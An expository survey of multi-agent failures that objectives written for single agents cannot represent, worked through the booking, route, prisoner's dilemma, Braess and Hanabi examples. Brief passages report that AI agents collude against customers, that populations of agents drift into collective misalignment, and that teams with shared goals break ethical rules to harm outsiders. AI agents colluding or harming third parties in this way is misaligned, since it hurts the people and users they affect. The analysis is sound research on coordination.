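# Multi-agent failures that objectives written for single agents cannot represent

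## What an objective for one agent says, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, for example by booking a table, driving a car, or writing and running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. The principal, or the company that built the agent, steers it with an *objective specification*, which is anything that specifies what the agent should pursue or avoid. Three forms are common. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the agent to collect as high a total as possible. A *prompt* is a set of written instructions that a language model receives along with its task. A *code of conduct* is a longer document, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which a developer uses in training so that the model follows it across many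 tasks.

All three normally address a single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers also test agents in isolation, although many will then work among others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can result. Competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty, even though every system carries out its objective correctly.

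A version with two booking agents and made-up numbers introduces the vocabulary. A *game* consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. Here each agent either holds one table for its principal or holds several and cancels the spares late. In each pair of payoffs, the payoff to A's principal comes first.

| | B holds one | B holds several |
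|---|---|---|
| **A holds one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds several** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's principal gets one more point if A holds several tables, whatever B does, and the same is true for B's principal if B holds several. So both agents hold several, and each principal gets 2 points. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Social welfare*, measured as the average of the principals' payoffs, is 2 at the equilibrium and would be 3 if each agent held one table. The *welfare regret* is the difference, which is 1. More capable or more loyal agents would not reduce it, because each agent already makes the best choice for its principal.

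### Permitted policies and the product set

The claim that specifications for single agents "cannot represent" a failure of this kind can be made precise in terms of *policies*. A policy is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does, or with what probability, for everything it might observe. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treated a task for one learning agent as a "set of acceptable policies". The same idea applies to prompts and codes of conduct, because a specification in any form permits some policies and rules out the rest.

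Let *S*₁ be the set of policies that the first agent's specification permits, and *S*₂ the set for the second. If nothing else constrains the agents, they may follow any pair of policies with one from *S*₁ and one from *S*₂. The set of all such pairs is called the product set, *S*₁ × *S*₂. A requirement on the two agents together is also a set of pairs, the acceptable ones. Separate specifications can capture that requirement if and only if its set of pairs is a product set.

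Many requirements, such as "Both agents are polite to callers", are products, since one can check each agent alone. But suppose two agents staff one telephone line and exactly one of them should answer each call. The acceptable pairs are (answer, stay silent) and (stay silent, answer). Any separate rules that allow both pairs must permit each agent to answer and to stay silent. Their product therefore also contains (answer, answer) and (stay silent, stay silent), so the rules allow both agents to take the call, or neither.

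One solution is to assign the roles in advance, so that the first agent always answers and the second never does. This pair of rules is a product policy and meets the requirement, but it loses the benefit of having two agents, because nobody answers if the first one breaks down. The other solution is a common signal. If both agents can see a call's number, the first can take the odd calls and the second the even ones. Game theorists call such a signal a correlation device. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (2023) likewise separates product policies, in which each agent acts independently, from correlated ones, and *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) describes correlation as a common source of randomness. With either solution, whoever writes one agent's rule has to know the other's, because "take the odd calls" is a good instruction only if the other agent's instructions cover the even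 ones.

Private coin tosses cannot replace assigned roles. If two agents answer independently with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that exactly one answers is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. That equals 1 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, which amounts to assigning roles. Copies of one model under one prompt have *p* = *q* unless something tells them apart, so the chance that exactly one answers is at most one half. At that maximum, both answer a quarter of the calls and neither answers another quarter. With *n* copies, the best choice is *p* = 1/*n*, and the chance that exactly one answers falls towards 37 per cent as *n* grows. Telling each agent to answer only if nobody else has can also fail, because two agents that check at the same moment will both find the line free.

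The difficulty predates language models and can arise in a single agent. Abel and colleagues consider an agent with two states and two actions, whose task is to use each action in exactly one state. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal, in which the agent uses the same action in both states. The reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what the agent does in the other state. However, a reward function can always single out one fixed, deterministic policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, and this corresponds to assigning the roles. A single agent can also remember what it did, so a designer can reward it based on its history, but two agents share no memory unless someone gives them one.

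Engineers who design distributed systems face the same problem when they split a specification of the whole system into parts for individual agents. *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2009) examines whether agents that each fulfil their part will together fulfil the whole. *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (2011) shows that they may not, because the local parts can interleave into a sequence of events that the global task does not contain. For one kind of violation, the repair is to let at least one agent observe both of the events concerned. Research on communication protocols uses the term "implied scenarios", which *Generalising Projection in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2021) explains as behaviours that every implementation must allow in addition to the specified ones. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal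 Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives conditions under which a split is correct. Each group of agents has a contract that states what it must guarantee and what it may assume about the agents outside it. Separate specifications can therefore be enough, provided that someone derives them from a specification of the whole.

### Three claims that often run together

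The telephone example supports the claim that no pair of separate rules can express exactly the acceptable combinations. Writers on multi-agent systems often mean something else.

One of the other claims concerns *control*. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Markov game, the standard model of several agents learning in a common environment, in which each agent's reward function takes all the agents' actions as input. A designer can therefore give both telephone agents 1 point when exactly one answers and 0 otherwise. This objective expresses the requirement perfectly but doesn't guarantee that the agents will meet it, because the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent always answers and the other never does. In the third, each agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to answer, half the calls go wrong, and neither agent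 can improve the result by changing only its own policy. The booking game is also a matter of control. "Hold one table" is a rule for one agent, and the trouble would disappear if both agents followed it, but A's specification cannot make B follow it.

The remaining claim concerns *composition*. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that safety, as they define it, does not compose. Experiments also suggest this. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to agree can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states, and *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes that alignment "does not compose by default". Conversely, *Artificial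 Organisations* (2026) argues that a group of unreliable members can behave reliably if information is strictly divided between roles. In the paper's impossible task, a system moved over five rounds from attempted fabrication towards refusal, which is slight evidence for that claim.

Claims about composition need the most care because they assume that each member met its specification. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, accepts the conclusion but concedes that the studies behind it use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Großmann also warns against inferring the specification from the result. It has to be fixed beforehand, because anyone who can decide after a bad outcome what the principal "really" intended can always find that some agent fell short, and then no failure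 will count as a failure of the group.

### Who holds that alignment belongs to groups

The argument in its present form goes back to Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 preprint that a journal published in 2019. Earlier in 2018, Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had classified the ways that optimising a measure hard can separate it from the goal it stands for, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Their categories mostly concerned one optimiser. Manheim then named five further failure modes that can arise when there are several: accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option.

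In a small model of accidental steering, every agent pushes up a measure that tracks its goal below a threshold *a*. Beyond *a* the relation reverses, and pushing further does harm. No agent can move the measure by as much as *a* alone, but together they can move it past *a*. If the threshold is 10 and each agent can add 4, two agents can add only 8, but three can add 12 and cause harm. A test of one agent would never reach the harmful range. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure narrowly, though, as one in which an agent damages its *own* outcome because of what others do. This excludes cases where agents prosper together at a third party's expense.

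Hammond and colleagues, who call Manheim's paper the closest to their own, also cover that case. They sort failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. In one of their experiments, two language models controlled vehicles that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had fine-tuned one model on the American practice of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Either convention works if both drivers follow it, so the acceptable pairs are (left, left) and (right, right). Like the telephone rule, this set of pairs is not a product of separate sets of acceptable actions for each driver.

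Hammond and colleagues define *conflict* as any outcome among agents with different but overlapping objectives where another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. The booking game and war are both examples. Conflict can arise even when each agent is aligned with its principal, because the agents inherit any divergence between their principals' interests. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as cooperation between sellers in a market whose customers depend on competition. Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to reduce miscoordination, because better communication helps agents that share an objective. They see no similar reason to expect less conflict or collusion, which greater capability may make worse.

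Several position papers have since drawn conclusions of varying strength. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) argues for treating alignment less as a fixed target and more as a social process. In its example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All share that aim, but the charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep its costs down. Even so, the paper defines "holistic alignment" in terms of a single agent, whose objectives must fit those of the others without harm to users' values or to humanity. Several later papers are similarly moderate. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats alignment as a property of the system that complements the training of each model, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous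 AI* (2026) argues that alignment depends on both models and institutions, and *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) calls alignment of the individual important but not sufficient.

Trivedi and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent can conform perfectly to its specification, including the values in it, and still make things worse because other agents, people and institutions adapt to it. The agent's performance then depends on an equilibrium that no single policy determines, so in their view getting the objective right is no longer what separates success from failure.

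*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that safety depends on the structure of interaction and not on the models. Four language-model agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) decided on 5,760 synthetic credit applications. Only their arrangement changed, while the model and prompts stayed the same throughout a run. When the agents spoke in turn and the last one decided, the approval rate of a small, 3-billion-parameter model ranged from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent depending on the order. When they voted separately and a judge combined the votes, the same model approved about 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores.

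The results support only a limited conclusion. An experiment that holds the agents constant can show that their arrangement matters, but not that changing the agents wouldn't help. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as judge did help, with approvals rising from 75 per cent for low credit scores to 90 per cent for high ones. The four agents also had different priorities, so the outcome was bound to depend somewhat on who spoke last. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the spread across speaking orders, with 14 percentage points for the larger model in one sentence and more than 21 in another.

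### The case that nothing new is needed

A simple objection to all of this is that an objective can refer to anything, including other agents. A reward function can take everyone's actions as input, a prompt can instruct an agent to check what its colleagues are doing, and a code of conduct can forbid price-fixing or hoarding tables. On this view, a bad result means that somebody left something out of a specification, and the fix is to add it. A company that runs all the agents can also treat them as a single agent whose policy is the joint policy, which makes "exactly one of you answers" an ordinary instruction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group this way.

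Much of this argument is right. It shows that an agent's objective can mention the group, and some evidence supports it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that the alignment training of single models does not automatically carry over to teams of them, but that a shared document of safety specifications and a designated safety lead are effective at restoring alignment. The study covers only Anthropic's Claude models. Its two remedies resemble the two solutions to the telephone problem, since a lead is an assigned role and a shared document works partly because every agent has the same one. A defender of single-agent specifications can count these remedies as better instructions, though a critic can reply that somebody had to write them for the team.

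The objection is weakest where the agents have different principals, because giving all agents one objective assumes that somebody can make them all accept it. Suppose A's principal tries to fix the booking game by telling A to maximise the average payoff. A now holds one table whatever B does. If B's principal does the same, both get 3. If not, B holds several tables and A's principal gets 1, a point less than if A had kept its original objective. Either principal could write the better objective, but neither gains by adopting it alone.

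The two camps, then, are divided more by who writes the specifications and what the writers know of one another than by what a specification can contain. This gives a test for any particular failure. We first check that each agent satisfied its own specification as it stood before the agents met, and state the requirement that the joint outcome broke. We then ask whether each agent's author, acting for one principal and unable to count on what the other authors would write, could and would have written a better specification that prevented the failure. If so, the separate specifications were at fault, and the remedy is to write better ones. If not, the requirement needed a *relational specification*, one whose satisfaction depends on the joint behaviour of two or more agents and which nobody can check one agent at a time. Someone had to write it for the agents as a group, even if the words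 then went into each agent's own instructions.

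## Two self-driving cars that each obey their passenger

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a formal model in which loyal agents can produce a poor result for the people they serve. A *delegation game* pairs each of several principals with one agent. Only the agents act, but each combination of their actions gives a payoff to every agent and a separate payoff to every principal. A problem of control occurs when an agent pursues something its principal does not want, or pursues the right thing badly. Problems of cooperation arise between the agents, and can remain when control is perfect.

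In their example, two self-driving cars each carry one passenger and can take the autobahn (route A) or a beachfront road (route B). A car's payoff is 6 for A and 2 for B. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. In the original example, the passengers' payoffs differ from the cars', so control fails as well. To isolate cooperation, suppose that each passenger has the same payoffs as their car. One table then shows the payoffs for both the cars and the passengers, with car 1's payoff first.

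| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Route A is therefore better for car 1 whatever car 2 does, and the same holds for car 2. Both take A, the only Nash equilibrium, and the average payoff is 3. If the cars split up, the average is 4, the highest of any combination. Sourbut and colleagues also define the *ideal welfare*, the average if every principal could get their best payoff at once. Here it is 6, which the cars cannot achieve because they cannot both be alone on A.

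The welfare regret is therefore 1, and giving one car a better instruction would not remove it. The pairs that reach 4 are (A, B) and (B, A), which do not form a product set, so if the cars are instructed separately, someone would have to decide in advance which car takes B. Neither passenger has a reason to volunteer, because a passenger whose car takes B while the other takes A gets 2 instead of 3.

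### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how well they get it). This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Value when both cars take A |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 for each car |
| Individual capability | An agent's payoff with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | 1 for each car |
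| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with those of the group as a whole | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | The agents' welfare with their worst equilibrium and their best outcome | 0 |

Payoff numbers have no natural scale, so the alignment measures use standardised payoffs. Each player's payoffs are standardised by subtracting a constant and dividing by the overall size of what remains. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's and the principal's standardised payoffs.

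In the original example, car 1's payoffs for the outcomes (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) are 3, 6, 2 and 0, and its passenger's are 2, 3, 4 and 3. Subtracting the midpoint, which is 3 for both, and dividing by the largest remaining number gives 0, 1, −1/3 and −1 for the car and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the passenger. The largest gap between the two is 4/3, so individual alignment is 1 − (4/3)/2 = 1/3. Sourbut and colleagues use the largest gap only to keep this illustration simple. Their general definition requires a measure of distance, such as the ordinary Euclidean one, under which only exactly opposite preferences score 0.

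Collective alignment uses the same standardised payoffs but compares each agent with the group's average, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It equals 1 only if all agents have identical preferences. Collective capability measures what share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents recover. In the route game that gap runs from 3 to 4, so cars with perfect individual capability and a collective capability of 0.5 would average at least 3.5.

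Each measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed. The two capabilities describe how the agents play, so changing them leaves the payoffs, and therefore both kinds of alignment, unchanged. One can change individual alignment by altering the principals' payoffs and keeping the agents' fixed. One can change collective alignment by altering the agents' payoffs, then adjusting the principals' until each agent's payoffs are as far from its principal's as before.

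If the cars do split up, the car on B gets 2 when it could have had 3. That is the worst possible response to a car on A, so the definition gives the car on B an individual capability of 0 for that outcome. The measures of individual and collective capability are therefore independent only if the first describes how an agent plays on its own and the second describes how the agents play when they work together. Sourbut and colleagues accordingly assume observations of both kinds of play when they estimate the measures from data. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) gives some experimental support for the distinction. Han varied the models' capability and the rules for sharing information separately, and found that better rules helped when the group was failing to build usable common information, but lost their advantage when a stronger model could do the same job directly.

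### How much the only equilibrium can lose

In the route game the regret is 1 on a scale from 0 to 6, but Lemma 2 of the paper shows that regret can be far greater in other games. Even with two agents, two actions, and perfect individual alignment and capability, welfare at the only equilibrium can fall almost all the way from the ideal to the average of the principals' lowest payoffs.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma proves it. Let *e* and *d* be small positive numbers.

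| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1 − *e*, 1 − *e* | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | *d*, *d* |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting gives 1 instead of 1 − *e*. If the other defects, defecting gives *d* instead of 0. Defecting is strictly better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Its average payoff is *d*, while mutual cooperation would give 1 − *e*. Each agent's payoffs run from 0 to 1, so the agents lose 1 − *e* − *d* of the range. With *e* and *d* both at 0.01, they get 0.01 each instead of 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent of the range. Making *e* and *d* smaller brings the loss as close to 100 per cent as we like.

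An agent in this game gains only 0.01 by defecting, but reduces a cooperating partner's payoff by 0.99. A principal who looks only at their own agent's payoffs would therefore not see how much harm defecting does. As with "hold one table" in the booking game, each specification could contain the rule "cooperate", but neither principal gains by adopting it.

Even agents with nearly the same preferences may not escape this, as Lemma 4 shows using a family of games known as the traveller's dilemma. In the standard version, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both travellers receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the traveller who made it and minus 2 for the other. If both claim 100, each gets 100, but a traveller who switches to 99 gets 101. The other then does best to claim 98, and the undercutting continues until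 both claim 2. Neither can then gain by changing only their own claim, because a higher claim would bring 0.

The average payoff has fallen from 100 to 2, a loss of 97 per cent of the range from 0 to 101. Yet the travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good. If the highest claim is 10,000 instead, the difference is still at most 4, but the loss exceeds 99.9 per cent. As the number of options grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the whole range. This happens because the travellers agree on the large differences between outcomes, which dominate the alignment measure, but undercut each other for gains of a single unit. Even two cars with the same objective can fail to coordinate, but the best outcome is then at least an equilibrium.

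### What limits the loss

Theorem 1 gives a four-term upper bound on the principals' welfare regret. The control term adds up each agent's misalignment with its principal, giving more weight to principals with stronger preferences. It is zero when every agent is perfectly aligned.

Another term, for individual mistakes, is the difference between the worst equilibrium of perfectly capable agents and the worst result agents can reach when each chooses slightly worse than its best response. Small mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose X and 0.009 each if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the one on X gets 0.01 and the one on Y gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose X, but if both are on Y, each gets 90 per cent of what it could get by switching alone. Agents that settle for 90 per cent can therefore stay on Y and get 0.009 each instead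 of 1. In the route game, by contrast, a mistake can help, because the average rises from 3 to 4 if one car takes B by accident while the other takes A.

The cooperation term is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, multiplied by the share of that gap the agents fail to recover. The theorem converts this term and the mistakes term from the agents' units of payoff into the principals'.

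The remaining term accounts for conversion rates that differ between pairs. Suppose two cars can save either passenger 1 ten minutes or passenger 2 six minutes, and car 2 counts each minute double. Each car still ranks the options as its passenger does. But if the cars maximise their combined score, they choose the second option, which scores 12 points instead of 10, and the passengers save six minutes instead of ten. The term vanishes if the conversion rates are equal or if the agents have identical preferences.

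When the cars in the route game are loyal and capable, only the cooperation term is left. If the cars recover none of the gap, this term equals 1, which is exactly the regret. Proposition 7, a companion result, uses collective alignment to set an upper limit on the gap between ideal and attainable welfare. With the payoffs standardised as above, that limit is 2, which is exactly the gap between 6 and 4.

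Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games for each setting. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easily agents can coordinate in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the theorem's limits became looser.

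The lemmas prove only that terrible games exist, so simulations are useful for showing how the measures behave on average. The simulations contained no agents that learned or made choices. The program drew payoffs at random, listed the outcomes consistent with the chosen capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Some of the increase therefore follows from the definitions, particularly for collective capability. A second set of simulations tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparison with outcomes that the agents may never produce.

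### The price of anarchy and a road that slows everyone down

Collective capability builds on the *price of anarchy*, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable social cost. According to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999 and Papadimitriou named it in 2001. Lemma 2 implies that the corresponding ratio of payoffs has no upper limit in general. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this ratio is 0.99 to 0.01, or 99.

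The ratio is often lower in traffic. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with the number of cars, the ratio is at most 4/3 when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and at most 5/2 when each driver counts individually. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that two parallel roads are enough to reach 4/3. Suppose one road always takes an hour and the other takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and needs an hour. With an even split, half would need an hour and half 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

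In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described how a new road can make every driver slower, which is now called Braess's paradox. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version with 18 agents. Two routes lead from the start to the destination. Each has one segment with a fixed cost of 210 and another whose cost is 10 times the number of agents on it. In equilibrium nine agents take each route, so each agent's total cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

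A zero-cost bridge now lets an agent combine the two variable segments and avoid both fixed ones. A variable segment costs at most 180, when all 18 agents use it, which is less than the 210 for a fixed segment. Every agent therefore takes the bridge, at a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. If only two agents used the bridge and eight took each of the old routes, the average cost would be about 298, so the price of anarchy is about 360/298, or 1.21. Every agent correctly minimises its own cost, but all of them would be better off if nobody could use the bridge.

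Goodyear and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, play this game for 40 rounds. The average number of agents on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how the prompt presented the earlier rounds. In an older experiment with 18 people, the average was 14.8. Prompts that summarised the history brought the models closer to equilibrium than full transcripts did. This improved individual play but generally lowered the models' payoffs on the network with the bridge.

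### Repetition, promises and tolls

The verdict on the route game depends on measuring welfare by the average. When the cars split up, the average rises from 3 to 4, but the passenger on B drops from 3 to 2. Someone who cared most about the worst-off passenger would prefer that both cars take A. None of the other three outcomes in the table helps one passenger without hurting the other. If those four outcomes were the only possibilities, the result would not count as a conflict under the definition that Hammond, Chan and colleagues use. Both passengers can gain only if they share the advantage of A over time, by lot, or through a payment. The prisoner's dilemma is a clearer failure because mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection.

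If the same two cars meet every day, they can take turns, and each passenger then averages 4. Suppose each car threatens to take A forever if the other ever takes A out of turn. A car whose turn it is to take B can gain 1 today by taking A instead, but it then gets 3 on every later day. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile if each day counts at least a third as much as the day before. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because both cars always taking A is still an equilibrium.

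In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues tested this with people. Their two-route game ranks the four payoffs in the same order as the route game. Most players in the 24 pairs that played at least 300 rounds began on the faster road, and 17 of the pairs eventually learned to alternate. The experimenters had helped by telling participants that varying their decisions could earn everyone more. Groups of four new players found taking turns harder. Strangers who meet once at a junction would have no chance to learn it.

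A central dispatcher could organise the turns instead. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) presents schedules that keep total travel time at its minimum every day and rotate drivers between the slow and fast routes. In a simulation of Barcelona, the schedules saved 670 vehicle-hours. Half the drivers' cycles evened out within 11 days, but 5 per cent took more than 90. A driver can still gain on a particular day by ignoring the schedule, so the scheme relies on drivers valuing the long-run benefit or on some penalty, such as expulsion.

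Communication alone does not help in a single meeting. A car that believes the other's promise to take B has even more reason to take A, where it would get 6 instead of 0. A common signal, which solved the telephone problem, fails for a similar reason. If a coin toss sends car 1 to B and car 2 to A, car 1 gets 2 by obeying and 3 by taking A anyway. The cars need a way to bind themselves. For example, the passenger on A could agree to give the other 2 points, leaving both with 4. Sourbut and colleagues treat such a device either as a change to the game or as part of the agents' collective capability. The second option keeps the measure general, but a high score then shows only that the agents cooperated, not how.

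A toll changes the incentives. Suppose a road authority charges 2 points for route A and returns the money to the public, so the toll is not a loss to society. A car that expects the other to take A now prefers B, which gives it 2 points instead of 1. A car that expects the other to take B still prefers A, which gives it 4 points instead of 0. Splitting up is now an equilibrium, as it is with any toll between 1 and 6. The cars can use a coin toss to decide which of them takes A, because neither gains by disobeying it. Without such a signal, they could end up in another equilibrium, in which each takes A 80% of the time and the average before tolls is only 3.2 points.

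Raising the costs of roads can help even when drivers bear the added costs in full. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that raising the costs of two parallel roads in the right way lowers the worst-case ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19.

A manufacturer could also build the toll into a car's objective. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with a reward that included the delay each car caused to other self-driving cars. In a small network with predictable traffic, average travel time fell from 62–66 seconds to 57–58 for those cars and from 64–70 to 51–52 for human drivers. But the best outcome in that network was already an equilibrium for selfish cars, so the new reward helped the cars learn a good equilibrium and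 did not have to overcome a conflict like the one in the route game. In the route game, a passenger whose car alone considered others would be worse off, which matters once principals choose their agents' objectives strategically.

The model treats the payoffs as known and the agents as already competent. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated learning on the same network, with 22 vehicles and a choice of two routes. A single self-driving car quickly learned the best route. When ten learned at the same time, each one's experience kept changing as the others adapted. Only two of the standard algorithms tested found the best solution, and only after very long training. Real cars may therefore do worse than their equilibrium.

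The model also gives each principal exactly one agent. A company that ran both cars and wanted the highest total payoff could send one along each route, though the passenger on B might object. Two competing fleets would face the original problem, because each operator would count only the delays to its own cars.

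## Agents that share one objective and still fail to coordinate

An obvious remedy for the route game is to give both cars the same objective, social welfare. Each car then scores an outcome by the average of the two passengers' payoffs, so the table needs only one number per cell.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3 | 4 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4 | 0 |

If both cars are on A, either can now raise the score from 3 to 4 by moving to B, so (A, A) is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A), and each reaches the maximum score of 4.

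A shared objective removes the whole problem in the booking game, because each agent then does best to hold one table whatever the other does. It also makes cooperating the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. A shared objective therefore removes conflicts of interest between the agents, but it does not protect outsiders, since a team with a shared business goal can still break ethical rules to reach it.

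The route game is harder because the best road for each car depends on what the other car does. If the cars run identical software and nothing tells them apart, both take A with the same probability *p*. The expected score is 3*p*² + 8*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8, where it equals 3.2. The cars then both take A 64 per cent of the time, split up 32 per cent and both take B 4 per cent. The welfare regret falls only from 1 to 0.8. Neither car can improve on this alone, because if the other takes A with probability 0.8, both roads give an expected score of 3.2.

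### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

The cars could reach 4 with a rule such as "the car with the lower number plate takes A". The opposite rule would work equally well if both cars used it. Such a rule is a *convention*, one of several workable arrangements that each agent follows because the others do. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of getting every agent to the same equilibrium when there are several. People often solve it with a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. For example, two friends who have lost each other might both go to a famous landmark.

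Machine learning can produce conventions by accident. In *self-play*, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and chance during training determines which of the good equilibria the pair settles on. The self-play score measures how well the agent does with its copy, while *cross-play* pairs it with a partner from an independent training run.

Suppose two companies each train cars for the route game in self-play. Each company's cars are equally likely to learn that car 1 takes A and car 2 takes B, or the reverse. Every car scores 4 with a partner from its own company. When car 1 comes from one company and car 2 from the other, their conventions match half the time and they score 4. A quarter of the time both take A and score 3, and a quarter of the time both take B and score 0. The cross-play average is 2.75, less than the 3 that cars serving only their own passengers would get.

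*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained in self-play agree on a 1-point lever with their training partner, but agents paired for the first time that each choose one of those nine at random match only a ninth of the time. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both identify.

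Their training method, other-play, leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. During training, the two players see the same game with its interchangeable parts relabelled at random. One player's lever 4 may be the other's lever 7, so always choosing lever 4 earns little. The 0.9 lever stays recognisable under every relabelling, so both players can learn to choose it.

### From 2.5 points to 24 in Hanabi

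Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team must play cards in order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good teams use them to convey more than colour or rank.

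The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Other-play shuffled the colours, which are the interchangeable parts of this game. The researchers also trained some agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
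| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, standard agents fail almost completely because their private codes are incompatible. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner treated that hint as "play your second card". Both agents had the same objective, and each played almost perfectly with its usual partner.

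An agent trained with other-play also scored higher with human partners than a leading self-play agent did. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Its training also included the card-prediction task, so other-play may not account for the whole difference.

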